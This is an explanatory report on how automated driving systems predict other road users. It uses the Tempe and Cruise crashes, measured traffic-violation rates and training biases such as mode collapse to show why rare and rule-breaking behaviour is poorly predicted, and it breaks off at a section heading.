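# Abnormal and rule-breaking road users: behaviour prediction and the limits of safety guarantees for automated driving

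## What a self-driving car assumes about other people on the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is active, including steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. Most of what it has to avoid is people walking, riding or driving. A vehicle at city speed needs tens of metres to stop, so braking only once a pedestrian stands in its lane is often too late. The software therefore estimates where everyone nearby could be over the next few seconds and picks a path that avoids those places. The estimate comes from a behavioural model, which can be a hand-written rule, a formula or a trained network. Engineers mostly build these models around what people usually do and what traffic law permits, which leaves the vehicle less prepared for anyone who does something else.

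A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how such a gap works. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle (SUV) was driving itself north on N. Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted it with an experimental ADS. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central median, at a point with no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The SUV struck the pedestrian at 39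 mph and killed her.

Radar detected the pedestrian early, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The problem was how the software used the detection. It first assigned each object a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then generated possible paths from the typical goal of that class and the object's tracking history (its previously recorded positions). The software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier tracking history.

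The NTSB's timeline shows the result. Apart from the first radar reading, the classes come from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left through lane |
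| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the evidence that the object was moving sideways. Even when a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software still predicted a path along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. From 5.2 to 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted only that she would stand still or move along the lane, never that she would cross the road.

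A steady "pedestrian" label would have helped only partly, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a midblock crossing from someone's measured velocity, as long as it kept detecting that person and classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross a street where the law does not allow it. In one passage, the NTSB says this omission is why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its later analysis lists the wrong class, the lost history and the missing goal as separate failures. That account fits the mechanism better, because the software assigned goals only after it had classified an object.

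The report's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the bad forecast mattered. ATG limited the system's own braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up no faster than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a full stop from 20 m/s (about 45 mph) takes about 42 metres, and the SUV was that close a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment the software classified what it had detected as a bicycle travelling along the neighbouring lane. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding one would have required harder braking than the design permitted. A feature called action suppression then held back any braking for one second, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began slowing gently.

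The crash had other causes besides the missing goal. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of the methamphetamine in her blood, among the contributing factors.

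ATG later changed the software to include crossing midblock among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. When the company simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted the crossing and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation. That version also combined better classification with the two changes to prediction, so the result doesn't show how much adding the new goal would have helped on its own.

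### Perception, prediction and planning

ATG's software had three stages in sequence, a layout that was long standard in the field. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates possible future paths for each object. Planning then chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), describes how the planner uses the predicted paths to rule out manoeuvres that could end in a collision. It also explains that a predictor should return several paths for each object, with a probability for each path, because a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left, for example, may do either.

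Nothing makes a planner of this kind brake for a possible future that is missing from its list. In Tempe, the planner's output was mostly consistent with its input. At 1.5 seconds before impact, given a stationary object partly in the lane, it produced a path around the object to the right. That path would have been sensible if the object had been stationary, but it was useless 0.3 seconds later.

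Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that predictors that rely on traffic rules have fewer futures to consider, but that human drivers often speed, change lanes across a solid line, turn from the wrong lane or run red lights. Assumptions about how road users will move can also be built into the structure of the software. Apollo, an open-source driving platform that they describe, has one predictor for objects that no lane constrains, another for vehicles keeping to a single lane and a third for movements across several lanes. Assigning an object to the single-lane predictor therefore limits which movements the software can predict for it.

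Some simpler predictors ignore crosswalks and people's goals. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians generally looks only one to two seconds ahead and typically extrapolates a person's current motion. The Volvo in Tempe came with an emergency braking system, but ATG switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system active. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

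Extrapolation may not be enough, however. An automated vehicle that reacted to pedestrians only in the last second or two would alarm both its passengers and the people walking in front of it, and Herman and colleagues argue that it has to predict further ahead. Over a longer period, what a person does depends on the road layout, the approaching traffic and where the person wants to go. Any forecast has to include assumptions about these things, so it again depends on assumptions about how people normally behave.

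The newest designs often have no separate prediction stage to examine for such assumptions. *BLUE* (2026) describes the field's move from chained modules to end-to-end models, single networks that map sensor input directly to driving actions. When these networks forecast, they may predict future camera images, as *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports most systems in its class do, or only internal features, as planned for *AutoE2E* (2026). Such a network still learns expectations about pedestrians from its training data, but its code may contain nothing like ATG's list of goals for an investigator to read.

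### The safety case

Before a vehicle goes on the road, somebody has to argue that the whole chain is good enough. That argument is usually called a safety case. The British standards body BSI defines it in its glossary entry *safety case* (2023) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific operating environment. The claim is only that the system is "acceptably" safe, since nobody can promise zero risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) starts from the definition of safety in road-vehicle standards, the absence of unreasonable risk, and concludes that the argument has to be about the risk that remains.

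Regulators now rely heavily on safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted its first regulation for driverless systems, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet final, because the parties to the underlying treaty have six months to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

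ATG had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash. A safety case for its Tempe tests would have had to claim that the vehicle was safe on mapped routes in and around the city, at up to 45 mph, by day and by night. That claim would have depended on one claim for each stage: the sensors detect people in time, the predicted paths include the ones those people go on to take, and the planner avoids every predicted path. If the second were false, the vehicle would be unsafe even if the other two were true.

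Writing down the second claim would also have exposed the problem with it. ATG trained its operators on a closed course to deal with jaywalking pedestrians, but its software never assigned jaywalking as a goal to any pedestrian. The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the vehicles were driving themselves, though the NTSB report elsewhere uses the word "occasionally". Relying on operators in this way can be defended for an experimental system, but the safety case then depends on their attention, which ATG rarely checked.

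### Rare behaviour and illegal behaviour

The design of a behavioural model has to separate how rare a behaviour is from whether it breaks a traffic rule. Describing the pedestrian in Tempe as an unusual person doing an unusual thing conflates the two. Nominal behaviour is common and follows the traffic rules, and it is what most models describe best. Abnormal behaviour is rare for the place and situation, whether or not it breaks a rule. Rule-violating behaviour breaks a traffic rule, whether it is rare or common. The last two categories overlap, but neither contains the other, as four examples from the same investigation show.

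- **Common and legal:** a car follows its lane up N. Mill Avenue. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north there.
- **Common and illegal:** a pedestrian crosses midblock between two signalised intersections, where Arizona law allows crossing only at a marked crosswalk.
- **Rare and legal:** someone wheels a bicycle over the marked crosswalk at the next intersection late in the evening. A one-day count just south of that intersection found only 66 pedestrians.
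- **Rare and illegal:** an oncoming driver strays into the test vehicle's lane. ATG's records from September 2016 to March 2018 contain one such incident, in which the operator steered away and hit a parked car.

Rule-breaking and rarity cause problems for different kinds of model. A model that experts write from the traffic code will leave out the midblock crossing, however common it is, but may handle the late-evening crosswalk well. A network trained on recordings of real traffic can learn a common violation, but it has few examples of rare behaviour to learn from, whether legal or not.

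Whether behaviour counts as rule-breaking or abnormal also depends on the place and the situation. Arizona bans midblock crossing between adjacent intersections with working signals, but on other streets a pedestrian may cross outside a crosswalk after giving way to vehicles. Rarity depends on which pedestrians are counted. Of the 93,162 pedestrian tracks that Herman and colleagues recorded in southern German towns, only 7% crossed the road, and roughly 40% of those crossings came from actors the team had hired to produce more of them. An ordinary crossing is therefore rare among everyone on the pavement but not among people standing at a zebra crossing, which is why the definition of abnormal refers to the place and the situation.

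### What a partial proof or test establishes

A proof or test that covers only some behaviours does not establish how safe a vehicle is when people behave differently. Suppose a manufacturer proves that its vehicle will never hit a pedestrian who crosses at a crosswalk, and the vehicle then passes a thousand track tests in which every pedestrian does so. Both results may be correct, but both cover only pedestrians who use crosswalks, so they are not enough to estimate the risk on a street where some people cross elsewhere. For that, the manufacturer would also need to know how often people cross elsewhere and what the vehicle does when they do.

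Driving on real roads adds some of the missing behaviour, but mileage alone does not show that the software can handle it. ATG's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The value of those trips as evidence about midblock crossings depends on how many included one, and on whether the software or the operator handled it.

Legal texts have the same difficulty. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios". How useful that document is for a street like N. Mill Avenue depends on whether someone crossing midblock at night counts as a relevant scenario.

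## How often road users break the rules, and how much harm follows

Whether midblock crossing counts as a relevant scenario depends partly on how often people do it. Published violation rates range from a small fraction of a percent to more than half. Some of that variation reflects real differences in behaviour, but much of it comes from how researchers define a violation and what they divide the number of violations by.

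### Six intersections in China

Some of the highest recent rates come from Chinese cities. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, flew drones over six signalised intersections in four cities and tracked about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours. They combined the tracks with a lane map and the timing of the traffic lights, and a program then labelled the violations. For each type of behaviour, the site with the highest rate was:

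| Behaviour | Highest rate | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle runs a red light | 18.06% | Chongqing, roundabout-like site |
| Motor vehicle crosses a solid line before the stop line | 52.86% | Chongqing, narrow site |
| Motor vehicle possibly driving the wrong way | 4.28% | Xi'an |
| Non-motorised vehicle runs a red light | 41.71% | Tianjin |
| Two-wheeler possibly riding the wrong way | 16.47% | Tianjin |
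| Pedestrian path outside the crosswalk | 57.70% | Tianjin |

A third site in Chongqing, where the roads meet at a skewed angle, had the second-highest rate of red-light running by motor vehicles, at 14.04%. The narrow Chongqing site had the highest rate of solid-line crossing, followed by Xi'an (26.36%), the roundabout-like site (23.66%) and Tianjin (20.98%). Rates at two intersections in the same city therefore differ by a factor of more than two, and a national average would be a poor estimate for either.

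The program labels violations using fixed rules, and records a red-light violation when a vehicle crosses its stop line or enters the middle of the intersection while the signal matched to its lane is red. If the program matches the wrong signal, it can flag a driver who obeyed the law. Chinese law generally lets drivers turn right on red, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those turns. If they didn't, the 18.06% could include many legal turns.

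The same rules also miss violations. They have no label for pedestrians who cross on red, so anyone who does this inside the crosswalk isn't counted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the map, the signal matching and the tracking carry over into the labels, and they leave a larger manual check for later. Until someone does that check, 18.06% is the rate at which a program flagged vehicles, and the true rate could be well below it.

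### How much a wrong signal matters

Missing or incorrect traffic-light data can inflate the measured rate of red-light running. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 530,000 short recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo made in six US cities. A car's cameras mostly see the traffic lights facing its own approach, so the dataset often lacks the state of the other lights, and some of the recorded states are wrong. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a red-light running rate of 15.7% with the original signals and 2.9% after filling in and correcting them.

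Their method infers the state of the traffic lights from how people drive. If cars approach a stop line at speed without slowing, the light is probably green, and if they brake to a halt, it is probably red. The method weights each vehicle's motion by how informative it is and overrides the recorded signal when the evidence is strong enough. It then picks the closest combination of lights that a real intersection could show, which rules out giving conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

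In one recording, several vehicles pass the stop line at high speed while the signal is recorded as red. It is much more likely that the recorded signal is wrong than that all of them ran the light. The inference is weaker for a single vehicle, because a lone driver who runs a red light at speed looks just like one with a green light. The correction method used by Yan and colleagues may therefore change the signal and erase a real violation. They explicitly aim for most vehicles not to run red lights, and then use the low violation rate as evidence that the correction worked.

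They also tested the method in a traffic simulator, where the true signals are known, and it recovered more than 96% of them. This supports the correction in ordinary traffic but is weaker evidence about real violators. The true rate in Waymo's recordings is probably much closer to 2.9% than to 15.7%, though it could be somewhat above 2.9%. Li and colleagues had signal timings for their intersections, so their error should be smaller than the error in Waymo's original data.

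### Breaches of written rules

For rules that don't involve a traffic light, researchers first have to turn legal language into something a computer can check. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did this for German rules on roads with separate carriageways. They wrote each rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, in the form

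$$\square(\text{premise} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion})$$

The lane-change rule requires that a car crossing a lane boundary always have a safe gap to the vehicle behind. A program checked every rule at each time step in recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China.

About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese recording broke the zipper rule, under which cars from two lanes take turns merging where one lane ends. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both recordings, roughly one lane change in four left no safe gap to the vehicle behind.

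That last figure depends heavily on the denominator. About 25% of the recorded lane changes were unsafe, but dividing unsafe lane changes by the total length of the recording gives a rate close to zero, because a car crosses a lane boundary for only a moment. The 25% figure is the useful one for a planner that has just detected a car starting to move over.

The definition of a safe gap matters just as much. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 20 m/s, that gap is 20 metres for a one-second reaction time and zero for an instant reaction. Esterle and colleagues assumed one second, and they say they found many more breaches than an earlier study because they included a reaction time.

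Esterle and colleagues also held Chinese drivers to German rules. Under the German code, a driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which German courts have interpreted as 10 km/h faster for trucks. The researchers applied the same figure to cars and found far more breaches in the Chinese recording, but the Chinese drivers may not have broken any rule that applied to them.

A yes-or-no count also treats a driver who is slightly too close the same as one who is almost touching the car in front. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the degree of compliance in Waymo's recordings. For following distance, it divided the actual gap by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, a gap recommended in the United States. A car that should leave 9 metres but leaves 8.5 scores 0.94, and any car that leaves enough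 room scores 1.

More than half of the drivers scored 1 for following distance, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. Bogdoll and colleagues scored speed by dividing the limit by the driver's speed. They excluded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit so that drivers stuck in traffic wouldn't count as obeying it. Drivers strictly kept to the limit more than 60% of the time, and scores below 0.75 were rare. The paper describes a score of 0.75 as 25% over the limit, but by its formula the driver is a third over. Small breaches of both rules are common, but large ones are unusual.

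Raw percentages from different studies are hard to compare, as the figures for crossing solid lines show. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) found that only 0.04% to 1.76% of tracked road users crossed a solid line in four datasets that developers use to train prediction models. In SinD 2.0, Li and colleagues found rates above 20% at four sites. Driving habits may explain part of the gap, but the studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at the stretch just before a stop line, where drivers sort themselves into turning lanes, while Kurenkov and colleagues divided by everyone in the recordings, including many who presumably never came near a solid line.

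### Pedestrians away from the crosswalk or on red

In SinD 2.0, the pedestrian violation rate ranged from 8.94% in Changchun to 57.70% in Tianjin and was above 50% at four of the six sites. Li and colleagues call this rate an aggregate path ratio and calculate it from the total distances people walk inside and outside the mapped crosswalks. It therefore appears to be the share of walking distance that falls outside the crosswalks, so someone who cuts the corner of a crosswalk adds to it. The Tianjin figure suggests that walking outside the lines is routine there, but it does not mean that 58% of pedestrians crossed illegally.

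The layout of the road explains some of this behaviour. The longest crossing that Li and colleagues observed at the Xi'an site was 35.2 metres, with no island in the middle. Crossing it takes 29 seconds at a typical walking speed of 1.2 m/s. People who start legally can still be in the road after the signal changes, so a vehicle with a green light may meet them.

Figures for crossing on red are harder to find. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure (2024)* describes a demonstration of automated shuttles at a trade fair, where pedestrians walked against a red signal 65 times in 208 intersection crossings. Most of them did it knowingly, to test what the shuttle would do. The figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate for ordinary streets, but it suggests that people may behave differently around a vehicle they expect to stop. A rate measured in traffic with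 human drivers could then be too low for a street with many automated vehicles.

The violation rate at an intersection depends on its design and enforcement as much as on the people who use it. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, describes a Philadelphia study in which a longer yellow phase reduced red-light violations by 36%, and cameras then cut them by a further 96%. If the second figure applies to the violations that remained, the two measures together left less than 3% of the original number.

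### Deaths and injuries

Red-light running kills about a thousand people a year in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, counted 1,086 deaths in 2023 (*Red light running*). *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations (2024)* quotes earlier IIHS totals of 1,109 for 2021 and 1,149 for 2022. Carrier Management reports that red-light running injured more than 136,000 people in 2023.

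Red-light running accounts for a little under 3% of all road deaths, based on the 39,254 motor vehicle crash deaths that IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* gives for 2024, though the two counts are a year apart. The share is about ten times as high at intersections with traffic lights. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Red Light* lists 90 fatal crashes inside such intersections in 2023, and in 26 of them (29%) state records cite a driver for disregarding the signal. An undated page from the City of Colorado Springs gives a similar figure of 28% for deaths at signalised intersections.

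In the Michigan data, 45% of the 6,270 crashes in which a driver disregarded the signal injured or killed someone, compared with 27% of the other crashes inside signalised intersections. This is probably because a driver who runs a red light often hits another car in the side at speed. Many of the victims had done nothing wrong. IIHS counts half of those killed in 2023 as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. An automated vehicle that obeys every signal is exposed to the same danger.

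None of this gives the risk of running a red light once. That also depends on how often people do it. Let $s$ be the share of crashes that involve a violation and $f$ the share of vehicles entering the intersection that commit one. The risk of a crash per violation, relative to the risk per legal entry, is then roughly

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{f/(1-f)}$$

In Michigan, $s$ is 6,270 out of 24,347, or about 26%. Nobody has a matching $f$ for the same intersections. If $f$ is 15.7%, the higher of the two Waymo rates, running a red light is about twice as dangerous as entering legally, but at the lower rate of 2.9% it is about twelve times as dangerous. This difference comes entirely from the quality of the signal data.

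A violation can be extremely dangerous each time it happens and still cause few deaths in total because it is rare. A manufacturer that ranked violations only by their share of crashes would put it near the bottom, although a vehicle that encountered it would be in serious danger.

### What the other party did in a driverless car's crash

Crashes of driverless vehicles should show what happens when other people break the rules around a car driven by software. They are also easy to misread, because short descriptions tend to focus on one person's mistake. On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise was involved in a crash in San Francisco. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap (2024)*, a pedestrian walked into a marked crosswalk after her signal had changed to "Do Not Walk". She crossed in front of the robotaxi and then into the path of a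 human-driven Nissan, which hit her. The robotaxi then struck and dragged her.

If crashes were classified by the other party's conduct, this one would be counted as a pedestrian crossing against the signal, which is accurate but omits that both vehicles also broke a rule. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The Nissan also accelerated towards her. The robotaxi's software was tracking the Nissan and the pedestrian when they collided, but it did not predict that the collision would change how either of them moved.

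In the United States, companies that operate driverless vehicles report their own crashes to the federal regulator and write the descriptions themselves. A company has more interest in mentioning that a pedestrian crossed against a red signal than that its own vehicle was accelerating. Even an honest description may omit what the vehicle predicted the pedestrian would do, if only the vehicle's logs contain that prediction. Counts based on these descriptions can show which violations occur in crashes involving driverless vehicles, but they are weak evidence about who could have prevented the crashes. They also leave out every violation that the vehicle handled without a crash.

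### Which violations are common enough to learn from

Recordings probably contain enough everyday violations for a prediction model to learn them. In SinD 2.0, the program flagged 19,550 violations by motor vehicles and 6,416 by pedestrians and riders in under 23 hours. Even if nine out of ten vehicle labels were wrong, almost 2,000 real violations would remain. Mild speeding, short following distances, solid-line crossing, riders going through red lights and pedestrians outside the crosswalk seem common enough for a model to learn, at least in places where they happen regularly.

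Cars run red lights at a rate of 2.9%, so a large dataset contains thousands of examples. A driver who enters half a second after the light changes will usually clear the intersection before cross traffic starts, whereas one who enters ten seconds after the change drives into moving traffic. Both are labelled as red-light violations, so a dataset can contain many violations but very few of the kind most likely to kill someone.

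For the rarest behaviour, errors in the data can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that one road user in 10,000 does something extreme, and that faulty tracking makes one in 1,000 appear to do it. Among the 53,000 road users in SinD 2.0, that would give about five real examples and 53 false ones. Existing datasets show signs of this problem. Bogdoll and colleagues found that the worst scores for following distance mostly came from overlapping vehicle detections. Kurenkov and colleagues found cars in one dataset apparently travelling at almost 100 m/s, and recommend filtering out both noise and undesirable human driving. Removing noise makes sense, but removing real violations as well leaves a model with even fewer examples of them.

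Driving the wrong way along a motorway almost certainly belongs in this rarest group. The wrong-way rates in SinD 2.0 don't show how often it happens, because the program behind them only compares a vehicle's heading with the nearest lane near an intersection, and it may count a driver who briefly swings across the centre line. Recording more ordinary traffic would add such rare cases very slowly, so a developer who wants a model to predict them has to get examples another way, such as from crash records, staged driving or simulation.

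## Why behavioural models favour normal behaviour

Developers choose which recordings to keep, train a network to minimise its average error, and usually judge it by average scores. All three steps favour common behaviour, so extra examples of rare behaviour do not guarantee that the model will predict it. Models that experts write by hand have a similar bias because they mostly describe people who know where they are going, notice traffic and want to avoid being hit.

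### What ends up in the training data

Developers train a learned predictor on short recordings of traffic, each split into a history, which the network receives as input, and a future, which it must predict. For nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded from cars, the usual split is two seconds of history and six seconds of future.

Collisions are almost absent from such data. If a busy intersection has ten crashes a year, a team that records it for 22.8 hours, the total length of SinD 2.0, has about one chance in forty of capturing one. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, note that even successful collision avoidance is often under-represented in training data, which makes it hard for a network to reproduce what people do in an emergency.

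The lack of crashes in the recordings also distorts what the network learns from ordinary conflicts. When two paths converge in a recording, somebody nearly always gives way in time. A network trained on thousands of these cases can learn that one party will yield, because it has almost no examples in which neither did. It also has few examples of how people move after an impact, which the Cruise robotaxi's software failed to predict in San Francisco.

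Close conflicts of any kind are also rare. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) counted 16,756 pairs of vehicles that appeared together in nuScenes. Only 351 pairs (2.1%) started on separate paths and then reached a shared stretch of road within six seconds of each other. In most of the other pairs, the vehicles followed one another, passed in separate lanes or never came near each other.

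Cleaning the data to remove noise can remove more of the unusual cases. For example, a filter that deletes tracks with implausible accelerations may also delete a real emergency swerve.

### How training averages rare cases away

Developers usually measure a prediction by its displacement error, the distance between where the model placed a road user and where that person really was. Let $c_t$ be the true position at time step $t$ and $\hat c_t$ the predicted one, over $T$ steps. The average and final displacement errors are

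$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat c_t - c_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat c_T - c_T\rVert$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce an error like this, averaged over all the examples. If the network can output only one path and training penalises the squared error, the best prediction is the average of all the futures that could follow from the same history. Suppose 99.5% of pedestrians at a given spot stay on the pavement and 0.5% end up 6 metres away in the road. The best single prediction moves the pedestrian 3 centimetres towards the road, which no planner would react to. If a road forks and half the drivers take each branch, the best single prediction is a path between the branches that no driver takes.

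Most current predictors avoid this by producing several paths, and developers commonly score them with a best-of-K error. The network outputs $K$ paths, and only the one closest to the truth counts:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat c_t^{(k)} - c_t\rVert$$

This score rewards variety, because a wrong path costs nothing as long as another one is close. But the number of paths is limited, so each one has to earn its place. Suppose a network has six paths and could use one of them for a violation that occurs in 0.5% of cases. When the violation happens, having that path reduces the error by 6 metres, so the mean error falls by

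$$0.005 \times 6\text{ m} = 0.03\text{ m}$$

If the network instead uses the sixth path to distinguish slightly faster from slightly slower normal driving, the mean error falls by 5 centimetres, so the trained network leaves out the violation. This is worse for the planner, because 5 centimetres rarely matter, while 6 metres can be the difference between someone being on the pavement and being in the middle of the road.

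With these numbers, a violation has to occur in more than 0.83% of cases for the model to keep its path. A developer could also give violations more weight in training. A weight of about 1.7 would be enough for the 0.5% violation, but one that occurs in one case in 10,000 would need a weight of more than 80. A weight that large would also multiply the effect of every tracking error that looks like a violation.

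Some training methods reward the network for accurate probabilities as well as accurate positions. In principle, a network trained this way can learn to assign the violation its correct probability of 0.5%. That helps only if the network's output includes a path with the violation and the planner doesn't discard paths with such a low probability.

A best-of-K score also makes predictions look more useful than they are on the road, where the correct path isn't known in advance. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor designed for rare and difficult cases. On nuScenes, its error six seconds ahead is 6.45 metres for a single path, 2.42 metres for the best of five and 1.99 metres for the best of ten. Even the best of five paths misses the true endpoint by more than 2 metres in half of all cases.

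### Maps and fixed lists of manoeuvres

Many predictors also receive a map showing lanes, crosswalks and sometimes traffic signals. Almost every recorded car follows a mapped lane in the permitted direction, so the network learns to rely on the map to predict where a car will go next. The map affects the prediction most when the car's motion is ambiguous. For example, nearly all recorded cars that drifted slightly towards the centre line returned to the middle of their lane, so the network will probably predict the same for a drifting car whose driver is falling asleep.

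The effect is stronger in networks that first choose a lane or destination and then draw a path to it. If the list of destinations contains no point on the wrong side of the road, the network cannot predict a car ending up there, even if the training data contain many wrong-way drivers. Some older statistical methods have the same limit. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that assign each car one of several predefined intentions, such as changing lane or following the car ahead. If a driver's intention is not on the list, these methods assign the nearest match, much as the software in Tempe assigned a woman crossing the road the goal of following a lane.

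Developers also add rules on purpose. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, the trucking company Aurora combines learned prediction with constraints that align its forecasts with driving rules. They also cite an earlier survey by Leon and Gavrilescu, who argue that a predictor should use physical limits and traffic rules to narrow down the futures it considers. This removes many absurd predictions, such as cars driving through buildings, and saves computing time. But drivers can easily break traffic rules, unlike physical limits, so a future excluded by a traffic rule can still happen.

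### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a network that should predict several different futures produces only variations of the most likely one. Hugenholtz and colleagues looked for it in situations where two vehicles are about to cross or merge and either could go first. If the network predicts only one order, the planner is unprepared for the other.

They worked out which vehicle goes first from how the line between the two turns as the vehicles pass through the intersection. The line turns clockwise if one goes first and counterclockwise if the other does, so adding up the changes in its angle gives the order, even when the predicted positions are some way off.

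The researchers tested whether both orders were still possible at a given moment by keeping the vehicles on their recorded paths and simulating two alternatives. In one, the first vehicle sped up while the second slowed down, and in the other they swapped roles. If neither simulation ended in a collision, both orders were possible. The researchers counted a mode collapse whenever a possible order was missing from all of the model's predictions. They stopped checking once only one order remained possible.

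They applied this test to the 41 suitable pairs in the part of nuScenes reserved for validation, using four predictors:

- AgentFormer, a learned network from 2021 that predicts five joint futures for all the vehicles in a scene.
- Categorical Traffic Transformer (CTT), a learned network with built-in categories for lanes and for who goes first.
- A constant-velocity model, which extends each vehicle's current speed and direction.
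- An "oracle", which knows the route each vehicle will take but not its speed, and tries to cover every possible order with five futures.

The results for predictions six seconds ahead were:

| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely future has the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| At least one future has the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| A possible order is missing | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
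| Right order still missing at the last moment when both were possible | 4.9% of pairs | 2.4% of pairs | 0% |

CTT is not in the table because the published version predicts only three seconds ahead. The futures it predicted were meant to differ but were all identical, some predictions were missing, and Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce the results its developers reported. They warn that its poor scores do not represent its real performance. The study is therefore evidence about only one working learned predictor, now five years old.

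The 69.8% is less serious than it sounds because it counts a missing order even if that order was very unlikely, and AgentFormer omitted more orders as the moment of decision approached and the outcome became clearer. The last row matters more for safety. In two of 41 pairs (4.9%), AgentFormer predicted no future with the right order just before that order became the only possible one. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the failure occurs when a planner has little time left to correct it.

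The predictions can be unstable. For 11 time steps of one recorded encounter, or about five seconds, either road user could still have gone first. AgentFormer predicted only one of the two possible orders in nine of those steps. In the other two, it predicted both but ranked the wrong one as more likely.

The displacement errors showed little of this. Over the whole validation set, AgentFormer had the lowest best-of-five average error, 2.86 metres compared with 3.56 for the oracle, even though the oracle always included the right order. A developer choosing between them on displacement error would pick AgentFormer, whose predictions sometimes leave out what actually happens.

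Part of the problem is that three pairs of vehicles, each with two possible orders, can produce up to eight combinations, and five futures cannot cover all eight. For this reason, even the oracle, which was designed to find possible orders, missed some.

The study also did not test whether networks predict violations. Its simulations keep acceleration and braking below 1.47 m/s², a limit for comfortable driving, and keep every vehicle on its recorded path. All the missing orders are therefore ordinary alternatives in which one driver goes before another. A network that omits those when it can predict only a limited number of paths seems unlikely to include a path for someone running a red light.

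### Where the large errors are

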